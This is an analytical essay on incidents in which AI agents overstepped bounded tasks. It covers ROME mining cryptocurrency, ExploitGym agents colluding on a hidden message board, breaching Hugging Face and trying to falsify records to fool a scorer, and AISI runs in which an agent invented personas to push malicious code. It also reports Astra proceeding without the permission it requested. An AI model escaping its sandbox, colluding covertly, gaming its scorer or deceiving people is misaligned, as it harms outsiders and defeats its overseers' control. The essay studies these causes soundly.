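Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers used to train ROME, an AI agent. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team training ROME suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. But the violations came back in several training runs, and their timestamps matched episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. According to the logs, ROME started the steps that produced the traffic.

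In its account of the incident, the team doesn't say which jobs ROME was doing at the time. But many of ROME's training jobs were bounded. The team built them from real software projects and gave each one a written task, source files and a set of tests that a correct solution would pass. Mining coins has no effect on whether a solution passes such tests. According to the team, the prompts hadn't asked for mining and the jobs didn't require it.

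The mining used time on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI training. The team reports that this took computing away from training, raised costs and created legal and reputational risk, but gives no amounts. Some of that GPU time might otherwise have gone unused, since the team explains elsewhere in the paper that many GPUs can stand nearly idle while the last few slow runs finish. Mining on an idle chip adds to the electricity bill without delaying the training.

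ROME therefore took something its makers needed, but doing so did not help with its task. This makes the case a poor example of either resource competition or incidental damage.

The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which combines two explanations, that the mining served a goal and that it was a by-product. If the mining was instrumental, the money had to serve some further goal. But money is useful only to an agent that lasts long enough to spend it, and the team reports nothing that ROME bought or tried to buy. Omohundro's chess robot would want money to get more computing power, whereas ROME turned computing power it already had into money.

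The mining is easier to reconcile with the training method if it was a side effect. The training system gives each finished run a single score, so if ROME repaired a program and also did some mining, a good score could reinforce both. ROME may also have learned about mining from its training text, since intruders often install mining programs on servers they break into. These are guesses, and the account includes no experiment that would test them.

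The team's remedy would make sense either way. The team wrote training jobs with similar temptations, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like the quickest solution, and trained ROME on examples that avoided such shortcuts.

### Seven hundred agents and one scorer

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent got some target software with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The task was bounded because an agent with its flag had nothing left to do.

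But for many of the agents, the task was impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's creators had intended this.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did next. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Some agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

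According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems, and copied credentials, private data and four private code repositories. One agent also took over a program that a bystander was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Others stored files in a stranger's account at a company OpenAI doesn't name. Most of this was the work of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

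METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the automated scorer would also check their records and reject any flag obtained without using the specified flaw, so they looked for a way to make a false success appear genuine. Some hoped that other people's ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this was the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers.

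OpenAI puts more weight on getting answers as the motive, and describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. The two accounts may apply to different stages. Agents were already asking one another for Hugging Face material on 8 July, when many were still trying to solve their tasks. By 11 July, many were convinced that their tasks had no genuine solution, so in their view there was no answer to steal. METR's evidence for the later motive is good but not complete. Its researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far too many to read in six days. They left most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

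OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. The attack on Hugging Face therefore couldn't have raised their scores. The agents had enough to finish but took much more because they were wrong about what counted as finished. The broom in the cauldron example faces a similar uncertainty, since "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

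### Nothing to lose

The broom, however, is careful because it is already almost sure to succeed. By contrast, if an agent with an impossible task expects to fail, even a reckless plan with some chance of working is an improvement.

A penalty has to be much larger to restrain an agent that will probably fail otherwise than to restrain the broom, which is already nearly certain to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has no chance of passing unless it breaks into another company, and that the break-in gives it a 1% chance. A penalty of 0.001 would stop the broom, but this agent expects to gain 0.01 from the break-in, ten times the penalty.

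OpenAI's findings from the message board fit this reasoning. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, whereas Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between low and high reasoning effort on more ordinary jobs. An agent with a solvable task can use the extra time to solve it.

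Some agents exploited the fact that others had nothing to lose. METR describes recruiters that looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to join experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. One recruiter pointed out that its target had already seen a calculated flag and so, in the agents' view, could no longer pass. The volunteers therefore risked little, but this does not explain why they agreed, since most of the benefit went to others. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

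METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% soon joined it. Barnett was right that models had become good at inferring what people care about, but the agents' behaviour counts against the hope that a model that can do this will also protect values its specification leaves out.

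Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do, with some caution. Hugging Face still lost control of its private data and credentials. Most of this is borderline competition, like reading a manager's mailbox to improve a draft.

A week earlier, the agents had competed for a shared machine in the ordinary sense, inside OpenAI. An internal service supplied software packages to many research jobs, and agents working on ExploitGym had also been using it to pass messages. Late on 4 July, their traffic made the service unavailable. The next day, after finding that agents had tampered with the service, OpenAI took it offline. This resembles the failed payroll job on the traveller's office server, except that the agents also lost the service.

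Staff noticed odd network activity on 27 June and traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run. Neth suggests watching a system and switching it off when things get worse. That depends on somebody recognising when things are getting worse, and here the signs looked minor until later.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training records of the models involved and found that similar behaviour had begun months before. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive files it couldn't reach. It reasoned at length about how to get them and tried, unsuccessfully, to break through to the internet. Four days later, an agent that needed an unreachable protein database left a note asking others to upload the file. This agent tried to get the missing data, whereas a protein prediction program with too little data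 produces a worse estimate and stops.

The training system rewarded some of these attempts. In one such case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way into where the original was stored and copied the library into its submission. In another, an agent had to publish a post that displayed a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself control of the machine and changed the time there.

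The first case is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward by a route the designers didn't intend. The second is harder to label, since the agent did exactly what the instruction said and perhaps had no permitted way to do it. Both jobs were bounded. The agent that changed the time had no further use for its control of the machine, and more control wouldn't have improved its score. These rewards could teach a model to look for other means when the permitted ones aren't enough.

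OpenAI found that the rate at which its models probed their surroundings in this way rose during one of the training runs behind the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat in a training run, but more serious messages, such as those sharing data the agents weren't meant to share, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit of messaging came from training in which agents had an official tool for working together. The agents that created the new message board in July had trained while an earlier one existed.

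This would explain both the peers' loyalty and the cheating, but the evidence comes from past records. To establish that the rewards caused the behaviour, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaved better on the same impossible tasks.

### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

A list of incidents doesn't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the jobs that went well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted those jobs too. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one evaluation in July 2026, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

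In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The number of runs for each model below was calculated from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 8% of all runs, but 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are less reliable than they look because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages offering to collaborate. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so its conduct raised the count for others.

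In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent was seeking the maintainer's trust and attention, and time spent dealing with the invented people was time the maintainer couldn't spend on the project. AISI found no lasting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance.

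AISI had designed the challenge so that agents could solve it inside the simulated network, and once an agent had the data, access to anyone else's software would add nothing. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its instructions, which put it in much the same position as the agents with impossible ExploitGym tasks. But AISI also found runs in which the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the simulated network.

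The instructions gave outsiders some protection without naming them. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI says it hadn't specifically told them not to deceive people over the internet, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Listing the permitted targets implicitly put everything else off limits, and most of the agents kept to the list.

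It is also uncertain whether the agents knew their targets were real. AISI's evidence is mixed. The doubt is greater in four incidents that Anthropic investigated, in which its Claude models acted on the open internet during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had then connected it by mistake. An agent that believes every computer it meets is part of the exercise may attack a real company without being indifferent to the harm.

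AISI has also run simulations that could not harm real outsiders. The simulations tested for supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people's programs rely on. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, engaged in this kind of unsanctioned activity more often than the company's previous models.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Asking the user first is one of the more promising safeguards in the benchmarks, but it works only if the agent waits for the answer.

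Astra did better than Sol in a different comparison, in which both models did OpenAI's own coding jobs in a simulation. OpenAI reports in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests, that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Socket gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 jobs, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000.

Astra overstepped more often than earlier OpenAI models in one test and about half as often as Sol in the other. The two measures aren't equivalent, because an automatic flag in a coding job can mean something much milder than an attack on other people's software. The coding jobs are closer to what most users ask for, and their results suggest that serious overreach is rare in such work. But OpenAI cautions that models may behave better when they recognise a test.

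### Which explanation fits

If instrumental convergence holds, agents should gather useful things whatever their job. Hundreds of agents with different targets did come to want the same access to the same company. But most were probably copies of one model, and all of them believed they faced the same scorer, so they are weak evidence about agents with very different final goals.

The solvable tasks are more informative. Agents working on them could also have used outside help, yet about 700 solvable tasks made up only 7% of those discussed on the board. Activity against Hugging Face also fell on 12 July, according to METR partly because many runs had ended and partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Agents that valued resources for any later use would have had less reason to stop. The agents' actual behaviour is closer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's second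 theorem, in which an agent has an incentive to take a neighbour's resources only if it can do better with them than without.

ROME's cryptocurrency mining looks more like the general drive to acquire resources that Omohundro described, because money is useful for almost anything. It also has the least published detail of these cases, and no one has shown that ROME had a use for the money.

Reward hacking explains the agents' interest in the scorer better than the other two explanations do. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in falsifying their own records, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In every case METR saw in which an agent gave its reasons, the agent wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. An agent that only wanted to break into its target would have no reason to care about those records. But reward hacking doesn't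 explain ROME, unless mining raised its score.

The case for blaming the tests rests partly on an experiment in which OpenAI reran ExploitGym after the incident, using the instructions and software it gives to customers of Codex, its programming agent. In preliminary results, the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than the incident implies. However, OpenAI took the measurement itself, and because it changed the instructions and software together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

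A faulty test can't explain why models taking the same test behave so differently. Five of the seven models in AISI's July runs took no unsanctioned actions, and in AISI's simulations Astra turned to attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Tasks can also be impossible outside tests, because a file is missing, a password has expired, or no flight to Lisbon that day costs less than 400 dollars.

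Anthropic has some evidence that this rarely leads to a serious attack. It searched its records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million matching transcripts, and found nothing as severe as the four known incidents. However, this search would miss damage done entirely inside a company's own network, and the review relied on one Anthropic model to judge the conduct of others.

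The explanations are mostly compatible. A broken task can leave an agent with no permitted way to succeed, and the agent's training affects whether it then gives up or looks for another way. Testers could separate these causes by giving full marks for a correct report that a task is impossible. Most of the overstepping should then stop if agents do it mainly because they have no acceptable way to finish. If training has made unauthorised access a habit, some agents will continue anyway, as some did in AISI's tests even though they could have solved the challenge as intended.
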